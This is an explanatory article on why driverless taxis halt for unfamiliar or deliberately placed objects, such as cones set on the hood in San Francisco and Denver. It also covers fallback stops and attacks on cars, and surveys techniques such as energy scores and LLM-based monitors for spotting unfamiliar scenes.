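# Why unexpected objects and situations stop driverless cars, and how operators respond

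## How a driverless car works and what makes it stop

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with no human driver on board. Passengers hail it with a phone app, and it works only within an area its operator has chosen. The sensors, computers and software that do the driving are called the *automated driving system*. Robotaxis have carried paying passengers in Phoenix since about 2020 and in Wuhan since 2022, and several thousand now drive in ordinary traffic.

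Most driverless car trips end as planned, but occasionally the car meets something its designers did not prepare it for, such as a dark traffic signal, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or an object someone placed to confuse it. The car may then stop in a traffic lane, or keep driving when it should have stopped. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects publicly documented cases of both. San Francisco's transportation agency complained in 2023 that robotaxis kept halting in traffic lanes and blocking buses and streetcars. Accounts from a California hearing in 2024 include cars that drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. An unplanned halt on the road is called a *stoppage*, though definitions differ on how long the halt must last.

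### The operators

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). It gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 US markets, according to a CNBC story that Formosa Deportiva published as *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026).

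Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, a third of them in Phoenix. The company calls these "rider-only" miles, which is slightly misleading because nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger, as Hubbard (2026) found from state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. When an empty car is blocked, nobody inside can describe the obstacle. Waymo also says its cars have had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That comparison covers only crashes, so it doesn't count a car that blocks a street for twenty minutes without touching anything.

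Tesla's service is younger and growing quickly. On November 25, 2026, the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,556 Tesla robotaxis, by the count in Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. These were Cybercabs, which are two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals, and Model Ys, which are ordinary Teslas. The working fleet may be smaller, because a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders, as Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes. In a safety report summarized in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), Tesla claims that its cars drove 3.1 million miles with no safety employee on board between January 22 and October 18, 2026, about as many as Waymo's cars now drive in a week.

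Zoox, an Amazon company, builds a carriage-like vehicle with two rows of seats facing each other and no human controls. By mid-November, its vehicles had driven over 3 million miles and carried nearly 1 million passengers in four US markets, according to The Las Vegas Focal's *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years. In exchange, Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, according to Reuters' *Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

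In China, the search company Baidu runs Apollo Go. Baidu (2026) reported more than 390 million autonomous kilometers (about 242 million miles) by October 31, 2026, and operations in 30 cities. This total includes trips with a safety driver in the car, so it covers a broader category of driving than Waymo's similar figure. In *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, Singh reports that in April, when the total was just over 300 million kilometers, about 190 million had been driverless. Singh also reports more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan alone.

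Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed, recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023, a month after one dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024.

### One second of driving

Suppose a robotaxi is traveling at 30 miles an hour, or about 13 meters per second, on a city street. A delivery van is stopped half in the lane 40 meters ahead, and someone is stepping out from behind it.

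A driverless car's cameras measure the brightness and color of the light arriving from each direction, many times a second. Only the cameras can tell a red signal from a green one or read the words on a sign. They don't measure distance directly, so software has to infer it from perspective, apparent size, or how things shift from one image to the next.

Lidar measures distance. It sends out pulses of laser light and times the echoes:

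distance = ½ × speed of light × time until the echo returns

The echo from the van comes back after about 267 billionths of a second. Many such pulses produce a three-dimensional cloud of points that shows the shape of the van and any visible part of the person. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, but smoke, fog and heavy rain scatter the pulses.

Radar does the same with radio waves. Its outlines are coarser, but it is less affected by bad weather. It also measures speed directly, because an echo from an approaching object has a slightly higher frequency than the wave the radar sent out (the Doppler effect).

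Operators disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Boshouwers explains in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo combines all three. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, judged lidar and radar too expensive and unnecessary. Critics answer that sun can blind a camera, fog or snow can block its view, and a car with only cameras can only estimate depth. Lidar and radar give a second and third measurement of where an object is, but they add much less about what it means, which is the hard part with a dark traffic signal or an officer's raised hand. Boshouwers therefore goes too far in saying that Waymo's hardware can check every decision against three sources.

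*Perception* software turns these measurements into objects, surfaces and signals. In this scene, it labels the van as a stationary vehicle and the partial shape behind it as a probable pedestrian, and gives each label a confidence score. Prediction software then estimates where each object could be over the next few seconds. The person may stop at the edge of the van or keep walking into the lane.

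The *planner* chooses the car's own path and speed. It compares candidates, such as braking in the lane, moving left across the center line, or continuing ahead, and rejects those that pass too close to someone or break a traffic rule. Here it chooses to brake. The control software converts that choice into brake pressure and steering angle. Braking firmly, at 4 meters per second squared, the car needs about 22 meters to stop. If the whole sequence took one second, the car would stop about 4 meters short of the van. With a two-second delay, it would still be moving when it reached the van. The sequence actually repeats several times a second, and each pass can correct the one before.

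Uncertainty can arise at any of these stages. Tandon and colleagues describe systems that estimate their confidence in object detection, in predictions of how other road users will move, and in the plan itself. An error at an early stage carries through to later ones. If the perception system labels a drifting plastic bag as a solid object, a planner that works correctly will still brake for it.

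Newer "end-to-end" systems merge some or all of these stages into one large neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) note in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that such a network must still contain the same capabilities implicitly. It still has to detect pedestrians, for example, but engineers have fewer intermediate results to inspect when they want to know why a car braked.

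### Unfamiliar things and hostile things

A robotaxi's *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, hours and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of automated driving. These limits change as the software changes. According to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), Tesla's paid service in Texas and Florida ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in early September 2026, and the company's head of AI said overnight driving needed one more piece of technology. By late November the service ran around the clock.

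An operational design domain lists conditions, but it cannot list every object that might appear in them. A sofa can fall off a truck at noon, in dry weather, on a street the car has driven many times. Engineers use the term *out-of-distribution input* for a scene or object unlike the data they used to train and test the system. Such a scene can consist of ordinary things. Any robotaxi's data will include traffic cones, but it may not include a single cone lying on its side in a lane of moving traffic, with no road works in sight.

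An *adversarial input* is an object, marking or signal that someone has arranged to make the system err. Denver has a current example. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, recounts a police report about a man who is said to have egged Waymo cars around 30 times since September 2026, and to have obstructed them with his Toyota and with traffic cones. (A cone on the hood works too.)

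The fallen cone got there by accident, and someone placed the one in Denver to stop the car, but the cameras record the same orange and the lidar the same shape. The software might pick up hints of intent from the surroundings, such as a man standing nearby with a carton of eggs, but it cannot count on them, so its rule for cones has to be tolerable in both cases. A car that pushed past cones to escape a prankster would also push past the cones around an open trench, which is a real danger. In August 2025, as Singh recalls, an Apollo Go car with a passenger aboard fell into a construction pit in Chongqing.

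### Four kinds of stop

A stranded robotaxi's computer usually keeps running, although people often say the car has "shut down". The sensors keep recording and the data link to the company stays open. The car may also set off again without warning, so it is safest to assume that it is on when walking in front of it. Tandon and colleagues list a case from 2022 in which San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that had no headlights on at night. After the officer walked away, the car moved forward a little, then stopped again and put on its hazard lights.

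What the software is doing meanwhile differs a good deal from one stop to the next.

Often a stopped car is waiting because its planner has found no path that its rules permit. For example, a truck may be blocking the lane, and the only way around it crosses a solid line into oncoming traffic. From the sidewalk, the car looks like it has a timid driver. Its brake lights are on, its hazard lights are often off, and it may creep forward and stop again. It continues when the truck leaves or a gap opens, and people at the company may never know it stopped.

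When a driverless car asks for help, it sends a request to a person at a distance and stays still until the answer comes. Under *remote assistance*, that person supplies information or advice, such as a suggested route through a construction site, and the software keeps driving. (Under *remote driving*, the distant person steers and brakes the car directly.) The car waits for a usable answer, so the length of the stop depends on how quickly somebody picks up the request and understands the scene. A bystander cannot tell whether the car has asked for help or how soon help will come.

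If no answer comes, or if the system can no longer continue the trip normally for some other reason, it begins a *fallback*. This stop is easier to recognize because the car slows, pulls toward the curb if it can, halts and turns on its hazard lights. The aim is to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which J3016 defines in part as a "stable, stopped condition", though standards differ on the details. According to Brettin and colleagues, J3016 provides for a fallback in two cases, when a relevant part of the system fails and when the car leaves its operational design domain. Neither case covers a sofa in the road on a sunny day, but Tandon and colleagues describe a broader practice, in which cars slow and stop whenever uncertainty arises.

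A fallback can also leave a car in a bad place. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including one group near a ramp. A car stopped this way stays there until conditions improve and the system or the company clears it to resume, or until someone comes to drive it away.

After a collision or a serious fault, the car must not move until someone has inspected it, either through its cameras or in person. It stays where it stopped, even at an odd angle or in the middle of a lane, and often has to be towed after the inspection. Pulling over can be the worst thing to do in this situation, though it is normally considerate. In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then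 pulled over, as it would in a fallback, and dragged her about 20 feet.

A fault can also stop many cars at once. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go cars halted in the middle of roads in Wuhan, and the police blamed a "system failure". Singh writes that the doors would open, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that China then suspended its authorization of robotaxis for several months and had restored it by July.

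## Finding the cause of a stop: the traffic cone on the hood

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco showed that they could stop a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its hood. This is probably the best-known type of stoppage. The companies' engineers could have looked up the cause, but the companies did not tell the reporters who asked, and people have been guessing ever since.

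### San Francisco, 2023

The activists belonged to Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars and for public transportation, mostly through street theater. Kerr joined them one night for *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones*, a report for the US radio network NPR. One organizer complained that residents had become "unwilling beta testers" of the new technology. The organizer also liked the image of a common traffic cone disabling a machine that had cost billions of dollars to develop. The organizer added that the group is not against technology, and many members say they work in the industry.

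Their rules were to stay off bus routes and to leave a car alone if it had a passenger. Kerr saw them run into an intersection with their cones, notice people inside the car, wish the passengers a good night and let the car go.

Safe Street Rebel timed the campaign for a vote by the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, on whether Waymo and Cruise could carry passengers around the clock. The group announced a "Week of Cone" and posted a video online in early July. One copy had more than three million views within two days, according to the local news site SFist (2023). The group complained that the cars block buses and emergency vehicles, create more traffic and put the public under surveillance, as Taylor (2023) reports in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*. The commission approved the expansion in August by three votes to one.

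SFist's initial doubt that the trick worked was reasonable, because the video's clips were two or three seconds long, too short to show whether a car stays stopped. In Kerr's account, which is better evidence, the activists checked that a Waymo was empty and put a cone on its hood. Its side lights began to flash, and it sat still in the middle of the street. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes the same sequence and adds that a car would normally stay stopped until someone came to remove the cone. It reports dozens of such incidents over a few months.

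Waymo said the group's understanding of how its cars operate was "incorrect", but didn't say what a correct understanding would be. It also called the protest vandalism and promised to report any interference to the police. SFist reports TechCrunch's objection that putting a cone on a hood isn't vandalism because it damages nothing. Cruise pointed to its free rides for night workers and its meal deliveries, and warned that obstructing its cars could cause congestion. A spokesperson told Taylor that the pranks had little impact on the fleet, which is believable, since Cruise was running 300 cars at night. Neither company would confirm or deny that a cone could stop a car, and neither answered NPR's questions about why it did.

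San Francisco's police and fire departments told reporters that driverless cars were not ready for public roads. KQED reports that they counted 55 cases in six months in which a driverless car got in the way of a rescue operation, none of them caused by a cone.

### Denver, 2026

The man who throws eggs at Waymos in Denver puts cones on the ground rather than on the hood. According to the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he stops his Toyota in front of a Waymo, takes cones from the trunk and places them around it "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". He throws the eggs on foot or from his seat, then drives off. He sometimes leaves the cones behind with the car still blocked in, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. The article also mentions that people in Phoenix egged driverless cars in a similar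 way in 2021.

A Waymo investigator gave the figure of about 30 incidents, and the company reported seven of them to the police. Nobody has publicly identified the man. Several writers suspect that he is a driver worried about his income, because his Toyota is registered to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing competitor of Waymo. That is plausible, but the registration is the only evidence for it. At least one of the cars had a passenger, Jeff Hunley, who filmed the attack. According to Attack of the Fanboy, he told the New York Times that he felt safe inside and doubted that the man had noticed him.

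Reports of the cost of the eggings differ widely. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, gives roughly $2,000 for all the incidents together. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, or $24,000 to $60,000 for 30 incidents. The smaller total is about $67 per incident, which might cover cleaning the car but hardly the time it spends out of service.

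The legal case depends on the amount. A deputy district attorney first called the incidents a civil matter, and the office's spokesman said there was no crime without damage. Stumpf reports that Waymo disagrees because it had to withdraw the cars and pay to have them cleaned. Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado, argues in Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones* that the cleaning costs probably meet the test for criminal mischief. Prosecutors have since begun collecting evidence of damage and are working with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man responsible.

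### Five possible causes

The cars in both cities stood still near a cone, but possibly for different reasons. At least five mechanisms could keep a car stopped, and they would lead to different behavior when someone removes the cone, moves it to the ground or replaces it with another object. The predictions below are based on how driverless cars generally work.

| Possible cause | Does the car set off as soon as the cone is gone? | Does a ring of cones on the ground also hold it? | Does another object on the hood also hold it? |
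|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle inside the car's safety margin | Yes | Yes, unless there is a gap wide enough for the car | Yes |
| A blocked sensor view | Probably, perhaps after a self-check | No | Yes, if it is tall and opaque |
| A cone taken for a road-works marker | Yes | Yes, perhaps even with a gap | No |
| An object in the zone where the software deletes echoes from the car's own body | Probably | No | Yes, depending on its size and position |
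| A rule against moving after possible contact | No, someone has to clear the car first | No | Yes |

Neither Waymo nor Cruise confirms any of the five in the public statements and news coverage of the two cases. All five are inferences, including those that news stories present as fact.

The simplest explanation is the safety margin, the clear space that the planner keeps around the car. A cone on the hood is already inside that space, so the planner rejects every path forward. The car cannot creep away from the cone because the cone moves with it. IFLScience favors this kind of explanation and suggests that the purpose is to keep a car from driving on with a pedestrian on or against its hood, though it offers this only as the likely answer.

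Research on other driving software makes this explanation more plausible. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that ordinary objects on the road can make driverless cars swerve, halt abruptly or stay put, partly because their makers program them to be overly conservative. A safety violation would be very serious, so the software may keep a car stopped even when it could drive safely. But Wan worked with open-source data, and the findings aren't specifically about Waymo or Cruise.

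The flashing lights fit less well with the idea that the cone only blocked the car's path. They are more typical of a fallback than of a car waiting for a path, and Kerr saw them start as soon as the cone was in place. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a company can also program the lights to flash whenever a car gets stuck in a lane.

A blocked sensor view would explain the lights, since losing part of the view ahead is a good reason to begin a fallback. This is the most popular explanation in the press. The Car Guide's *Self-Driving Car Opponents Have a New Weapon* says the cone keeps the roof-mounted cameras and lidar from working properly, and Hackaday (2023) also says it blocks the sensors. Both state this as fact, but NPR, which had asked the companies, called the cause unclear.

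The geometry shows how a small object could matter. Suppose that part of the cone is 20 centimeters wide and stands 1.5 meters in front of a sensor, at the same height. At a distance of 40 meters, it hides a strip of the street more than 5 meters wide:

hidden width = 0.2 m × (40 m ÷ 1.5 m) ≈ 5.3 m

A pedestrian or a whole van would fit in that strip, but a robotaxi's other sensors, mounted elsewhere, can see around the cone. Whether the remaining view is good enough depends on limits each company sets. A blocked view doesn't explain what happened in Denver very well, because cones standing on the road are well below the roof sensors.

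Cuthbertson offers a different explanation, that the software treats a cone on the hood as an active construction hazard that the car may not pass. There are good reasons for strict rules about cones. In August 2023, during the San Francisco protests, a driverless car drove into a construction site in the city and sank into wet cement. But a cone that marks a closed lane stands on the road, so this account can explain the San Francisco stops only if the software accepts a cone about a meter above the ground as a valid marker.

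There is also some evidence that the stops had little to do with how the software interprets cones. According to The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones*, the activists claimed in their videos that any fairly large object on the hood would stop the car, and they recommended cones mainly for convenience. This is only the activists' word, but they had more practice at stopping the cars this way than anyone else.

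In Denver, where the cones were on the ground, the construction explanation is much more natural. Tangermann writes that the cars' programming makes cones into no-go zones, but later in the same article attributes the stops to obstructed cameras. The construction explanation is still hard to tell apart from the safety margin, because a tight ring of buckets would hold a car just as well. If the ring had a gap wide enough to drive through, a car that was only avoiding obstacles would use it, while one that took the cones for a closed lane might stay. The Denver reports don't give the spacing. There was also a Toyota in front of the car and a man walking around it. Jalopnik reports that some cars remained blocked in by the cones. If the man and the Toyota had gone by then, the cones were enough by themselves to hold the cars.

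The fourth, less familiar mechanism involves how the software filters lidar data. A lidar on the roof also receives echoes from the car's own hood and mirrors. To keep the car from braking for these echoes, engineers typically have the software delete all points within a box around the body. A cone on the hood may stand partly inside this box. Its lower part would then disappear from the lidar data, leaving the top floating, while the cameras still showed a whole cone. Deleting the points would not stop the car by itself and, if anything, would make it more likely to drive. The stop would have to come from the part of the cone outside the box, or from a rule for handling conflicting sensor data. This is possible, but the news accounts contain no observation that would test it.

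The last possibility is that the car reacts to being touched. Setting a cone on the hood bumps the car slightly, and the software might treat the bump as a collision. The car would then wait for an inspection even after the cone was gone. Electrek (2023) wrote that the cars were stationary until someone removed the cone "or the system is rebooted". If a restart freed a car with the cone still on it, that would be strong evidence for a stored "do not move" command of this kind, because a restart would not move the cone or change what the sensors see. But the phrase probably just means that company staff sometimes had to come out.

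The press accounts of 2023 omit the most helpful observation, how long a car took to start moving after someone removed the cone. A delay of a few seconds would practically eliminate a contact rule as the cause, while a delay of several minutes and a phone call would make it the most likely cause.

An engineer at the company can find the cause much more easily, because a driverless car records the reasons for its decisions as well as its movements. In October 2020, a Waymo with a backup driver braked on an open road in Chandler, Arizona, for no visible reason, and a pickup truck clipped it from behind. Phoenix New Times' *Angry Residents, Abrupt Stops* quotes the backup driver's statement to the police that the car "gave a code to the effect of 'stop recommended'". Police and bystanders rarely see such codes. This one does not explain much, but the full log should show which part of the system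 triggered the stop and what it had detected just before.

After a coning, the engineer would check the log to see whether the cone appeared in the list of detected objects, and where. The engineer would also check whether the planner had rejected every path, whether a sensor had reported a blocked view, and whether any part of the system had registered a collision. More than one of these may be true. A cone on the hood could block both the path and the view, and the car would stay stopped until both were clear. Waymo and Cruise wrote their software separately, so the cause could differ between their fleets.

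On the public evidence, the safety margin and the blocked view are the most likely explanations for the San Francisco stops, and road works are the least likely. In Denver, the safety margin alone is enough to explain what happened, though a special rule for cones may also have contributed.

### People who block or attack cars

A person can stop a driverless car without a cone. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) explains that designers make the cars stay still when someone is close by, and that people can use this to threaten the passengers.

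Human drivers also brake for people in the road. In July 2022, a pedestrian ran out in front of a self-driving Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and the safety driver took over and braked to a halt, according to InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California*. The pedestrian then jumped on the hood. If the person in front turns out to mean harm, a human driver who has stopped will look for a way out, while the software will usually keep waiting.

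Crowds have attacked empty cars that had stopped. In February 2024, a Waymo stopped in a street full of people celebrating Chinese New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown, and the crowd smashed it and set it on fire, according to KQED. In January 2025, a group surrounded another Waymo at a red light in Los Angeles at about 4 a.m., tore off a door and shattered the windows, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Group vandalizes Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles’ Beverly Grove neighborhood, police say* (2025).

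San Francisco prosecutors took a similar case to court in August 2025, charging a man with three counts of vandalism over $400 and one count under $400, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). The complaint alleges that he dove onto the hood of a Waymo in July and put a cone on its sensors, and that in August he caved in the windshield of another while a passenger sat inside, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*. These charges were easier to bring than any in Denver because broken glass and slashed tires are clearly damage, while egg may not be.

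An incident in San Francisco in January 2026 started a wider argument. Doug Fulop, a tech worker, was riding home at night in a Waymo with two other people when a man crossed in front of the car, turned back and screamed at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car, and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The passengers called Waymo's support line. Staff told them to stay inside, and nobody could override the stop, according to SFist. Onlookers gathered, and some cheered the man on. After about six minutes he stepped far enough away for the car to drive off, and the police arrived later.

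The car left soon after the man moved away, although he had been hitting it for minutes. This fits a car that stops while someone is inside its safety margin. A car that had to stay in place after any contact until staff inspected it would probably have stayed longer. Unless someone at Waymo cleared the car at that very moment, its software in 2026 had no such rule for blows to the windows. This makes a contact rule less likely to explain the cone stops too, but only slightly, because the software was years older in 2023 and half of the cone story concerns Cruise.

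Fulop has stopped using Waymo at night. "This can't be the policy to be trapped there," he told the New York Times. A taxi driver would have driven away. The Autopian argues that people could always assume a car on the road was driven by someone who belonged to the surrounding culture and understood roughly what was going on. A driverless car may measure its distance to the man very precisely without recognizing that he is threatening anyone.

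The case for staying still is nevertheless strong. A robotaxi weighs about two tons, and the person next to it is unprotected. Before driving off, the software would have to judge from a few seconds of video that someone is an attacker, but people also bang on cars because they need help, because the car is about to run over something, or because they are police officers. If the software judged wrongly, the car could run over someone who had done nothing. Even if it judged correctly, running over a drunk man for punching a window would not be acceptable. A Cruise car dragged a woman along the street in October 2023, which shows the danger of moving off with a person close by. Driving off in response to pounding would also create a security problem, because anyone could pound on a car to make it move, possibly into other pedestrians.

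These are convincing reasons not to drive at people, but Fulop's complaint is that staying still also puts the passengers at risk. The glass may break before the police come, and the longer the car predictably waits, the more attractive a target it becomes for anyone who wants to frighten the people inside. An empty car can wait, since only the operator's property and other people's time are at stake, but waiting is harder to justify with passengers aboard.

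Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology writer, sees it differently from Fulop. He was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five people on e-bikes surrounded it, banged on the windows and tried the doors. He told the Times that he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, because the cameras were recording everything and a driver might have panicked and pressed him to hand over his wallet or phone.

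Instead of driving at an attacker or waiting for him to lose interest, a car could back away if the street behind it is clear. It could also leave sooner. An attacker who walks around a car, hitting one window after another, is often not in front of it, so how long the attack lasts depends on how far away he must be before the software considers the way clear. Shortening that distance for a car under attack would carry some risk for bystanders, but much less than pushing through people. A remote worker or the software would have to recognize the attack reliably, which is difficult but easier than judging intentions from a single frame, because six minutes of punching is fairly clear evidence of an attack.

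### Changes since 2023

Waymo's cars have come to drive somewhat more aggressively and more like humans over the years, as SFist notes in its account of the January attack, but they remain very cautious around pedestrians, especially at crosswalks. A car that merges or takes its turn at an intersection more aggressively may still respond the same way to a person or a cone right in front of it.

The Denver case suggests that little has changed for cones on the ground, since a man with a trunkful of them could hold up Waymo's cars in the fall of 2026. Stopping for cones may also be the right behavior, because they usually mark a real hazard. A better test of progress would be how quickly the car or a remote worker recognizes that these cones aren't part of any road works, and how soon the car drives on after the man has gone. The news reports don't give either time.

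All the detailed observations of cones on hoods date from 2023. The 2025 San Francisco complaint mentions a cone on a Waymo's sensors, but CBS News doesn't report whether the cone kept the car from moving, and the car would have stopped anyway because a man was on its hood. Waymo may have changed its software since 2023 so that a car can recognize a cone on its own hood and request help at once, but somebody would still have to come and remove the cone.

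## Detecting that something is unfamiliar

A driverless car that treats something new as ordinary and drives on is usually more dangerous than one that stops for a traffic cone. In San Francisco in 2023, one Cruise car drove into wet concrete and two others drove into fallen overhead wires. To avoid such mistakes, the software has to detect that a scene is unlike its training data. A standard *classifier*, the program that assigns each object to a category, doesn't do this on its own.

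### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

A classifier has a fixed list of categories, such as vehicle, pedestrian and cone. It computes a raw score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of a category = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all categories

The probabilities always add up to 1, and the list usually has no entry for "none of these". Suppose a sofa lying in the lane scores 8 for vehicle, 3 for pedestrian and 2 for cone. Softmax gives it a 99 percent probability of being a vehicle. If the sofa had scored only 2, −3 and −4, the result would still be 99 percent, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 99 percent means only that the sofa looks much more like a vehicle than like a pedestrian or a cone, and it may not look much like a vehicle.

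Training adds to the problem because it rewards high confidence, and the network learns boundaries that separate the categories from one another. Training does little to determine the output for objects unlike any training example. A strange object can fall far on the vehicle side of the boundary and be classified as a vehicle with higher confidence than a real van parked at an odd angle.

A strange object can also resemble a familiar one in the details that the network uses, such as texture or shape, even when the two differ completely in meaning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the feature gap. Fresh concrete and finished road are a plausible example.

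Hodge and colleagues use a traffic sign detector to illustrate three sources of unfamiliar inputs. If the detector was built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that is in the training data, because its developers tuned it for the best overall score. The car may misread all three signs in the same way, but each has a different remedy: keeping the car in Europe for the first, collecting more images for the second, and changing the training for the third.

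### Measuring unfamiliarity

Most detection methods reduce a scene or an object to one number and raise an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. The cheapest method uses the probabilities that the classifier has already computed:

alarm if the highest probability is below the threshold

With a threshold of 90 percent, the method doesn't flag the sofa as unfamiliar. It still has some value, because unfamiliar objects tend to get lower confidence scores than familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several such scores. None was best on every dataset, but this simple one did best overall.

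The *energy score* uses the raw scores directly, so it keeps the information that softmax discards:

energy = −log(sum of e^(score) over all categories)

Familiar objects tend to have low energy. The sofa with scores of 8, 3 and 2 has an energy of about −8, and the one with 2, −3 and −4 has about −2. An alarm for anything above −5 would catch the second sofa but miss the first, because this method also fails when the network gives an unfamiliar object high raw scores.

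Another approach looks at what happens inside the network before it chooses a category. The inner layers turn an image into a long list of numbers, the *feature vector*, and similar objects usually get similar vectors. For each category, engineers calculate the average vector μ of the training examples and a matrix Σ that describes how they vary. The distance of a new object with vector f from that category is then:

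distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an object's features are from the average for a category, and gives a deviation more weight if the training examples hardly vary in that direction. The system raises an alarm if the object is far from every category. A simpler method measures the distance to the nearest stored examples, so it makes no assumption about how each category spreads out. Either method can catch a sofa that the classifier labels a vehicle with 99 percent confidence, if the sofa's features differ from those of vehicles, but neither helps much with the feature gap.

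Engineers can also train several networks on the same task and compare their answers. If network m gives a probability pₘ and the average is p̄, one measure of disagreement is:

disagreement = average of (pₘ − p̄)² over all the networks

Training leads the networks to produce similar outputs for familiar objects, but nothing in it makes their outputs match for an unfamiliar one, such as a sofa. However, five networks need about five times as much computation as one, and networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. Running one network several times with random parts switched off approximates this method with less computation. Hodge and colleagues consider both versions inadequate for most safety-critical uses while a system is operating, but suitable for testing it beforehand.

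A fifth method needs no categories at all. An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on ordinary road scenes, it should rebuild a road well and a sofa badly:

reconstruction error = average of (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)²

The error also shows where in the image the unfamiliar object is. This method is weaker on borderline cases, and Hodge and colleagues report that combining it with the Mahalanobis distance helps. The method could still miss a dangerous object that is easy to reconstruct, such as a gray slab on a gray road.

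A monitor can also track any of these scores over a short stretch of video instead of a single image, which may help it detect odd movement. None of the scores measures danger, though. Hodge and colleagues warn against equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe", because a system can often handle a new situation well, such as a street with a new mural.

### Monitors built on language models

Some scenes are strange even though every object in them is ordinary. A truck may be carrying traffic lights that are switched off, or a billboard may show a picture of a stop sign. A classifier that detects a traffic light on the truck is correct, but the car should not treat that light as a signal.

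Language models contain a lot of general knowledge about what belongs where. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called AESOP that uses this knowledge and has a fast stage and a slow one.

In the fast stage, an object detector produces a list of what the camera shows. A language model turns the list into an *embedding*, a vector that represents its meaning. AESOP then compares this vector, e, with stored vectors eᵢ from earlier trips on which everything went well:

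score = −(largest value of (eᵢ · e) ÷ (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖) among the stored vectors)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A scene that exactly matches a stored one scores −1, and the score rises as the best match gets worse. To set the threshold, the developers score each stored scene against all the others and choose a value that 95 percent of the scores fall below, so about 5 percent of normal scenes will raise an alarm.

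An alarm starts the slow stage, in which a larger language model reads a description of the scene and either dismisses the alarm or chooses one of several prepared fallbacks. In a test with a real drone, a computer keyboard on the ground set off the alarm. The slow stage correctly dismissed the alarm, and the drone landed as planned.

The planner also has to allow for the time the slow stage takes. AESOP keeps several escape routes open that all begin with the same stretch of movement, so each is still possible when the slow stage finishes. The drone usually slows down while it waits. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the recovery area the language model had chosen. It did so in 23 percent of cases with a planner that ignored the delay, and in 15 percent with one that began looking for an escape route after the alarm.

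The fast stage takes about 0.05 seconds on a small onboard computer when it uses a small language model, and a car going 30 miles an hour covers less than a meter in that time. Step-by-step reasoning over a network took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which the car would travel about 41 meters, and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4, in which it would travel about 250 meters. These models are now old, and newer ones reason much better, but the car still needs a way to stay safe while it waits for the answer.

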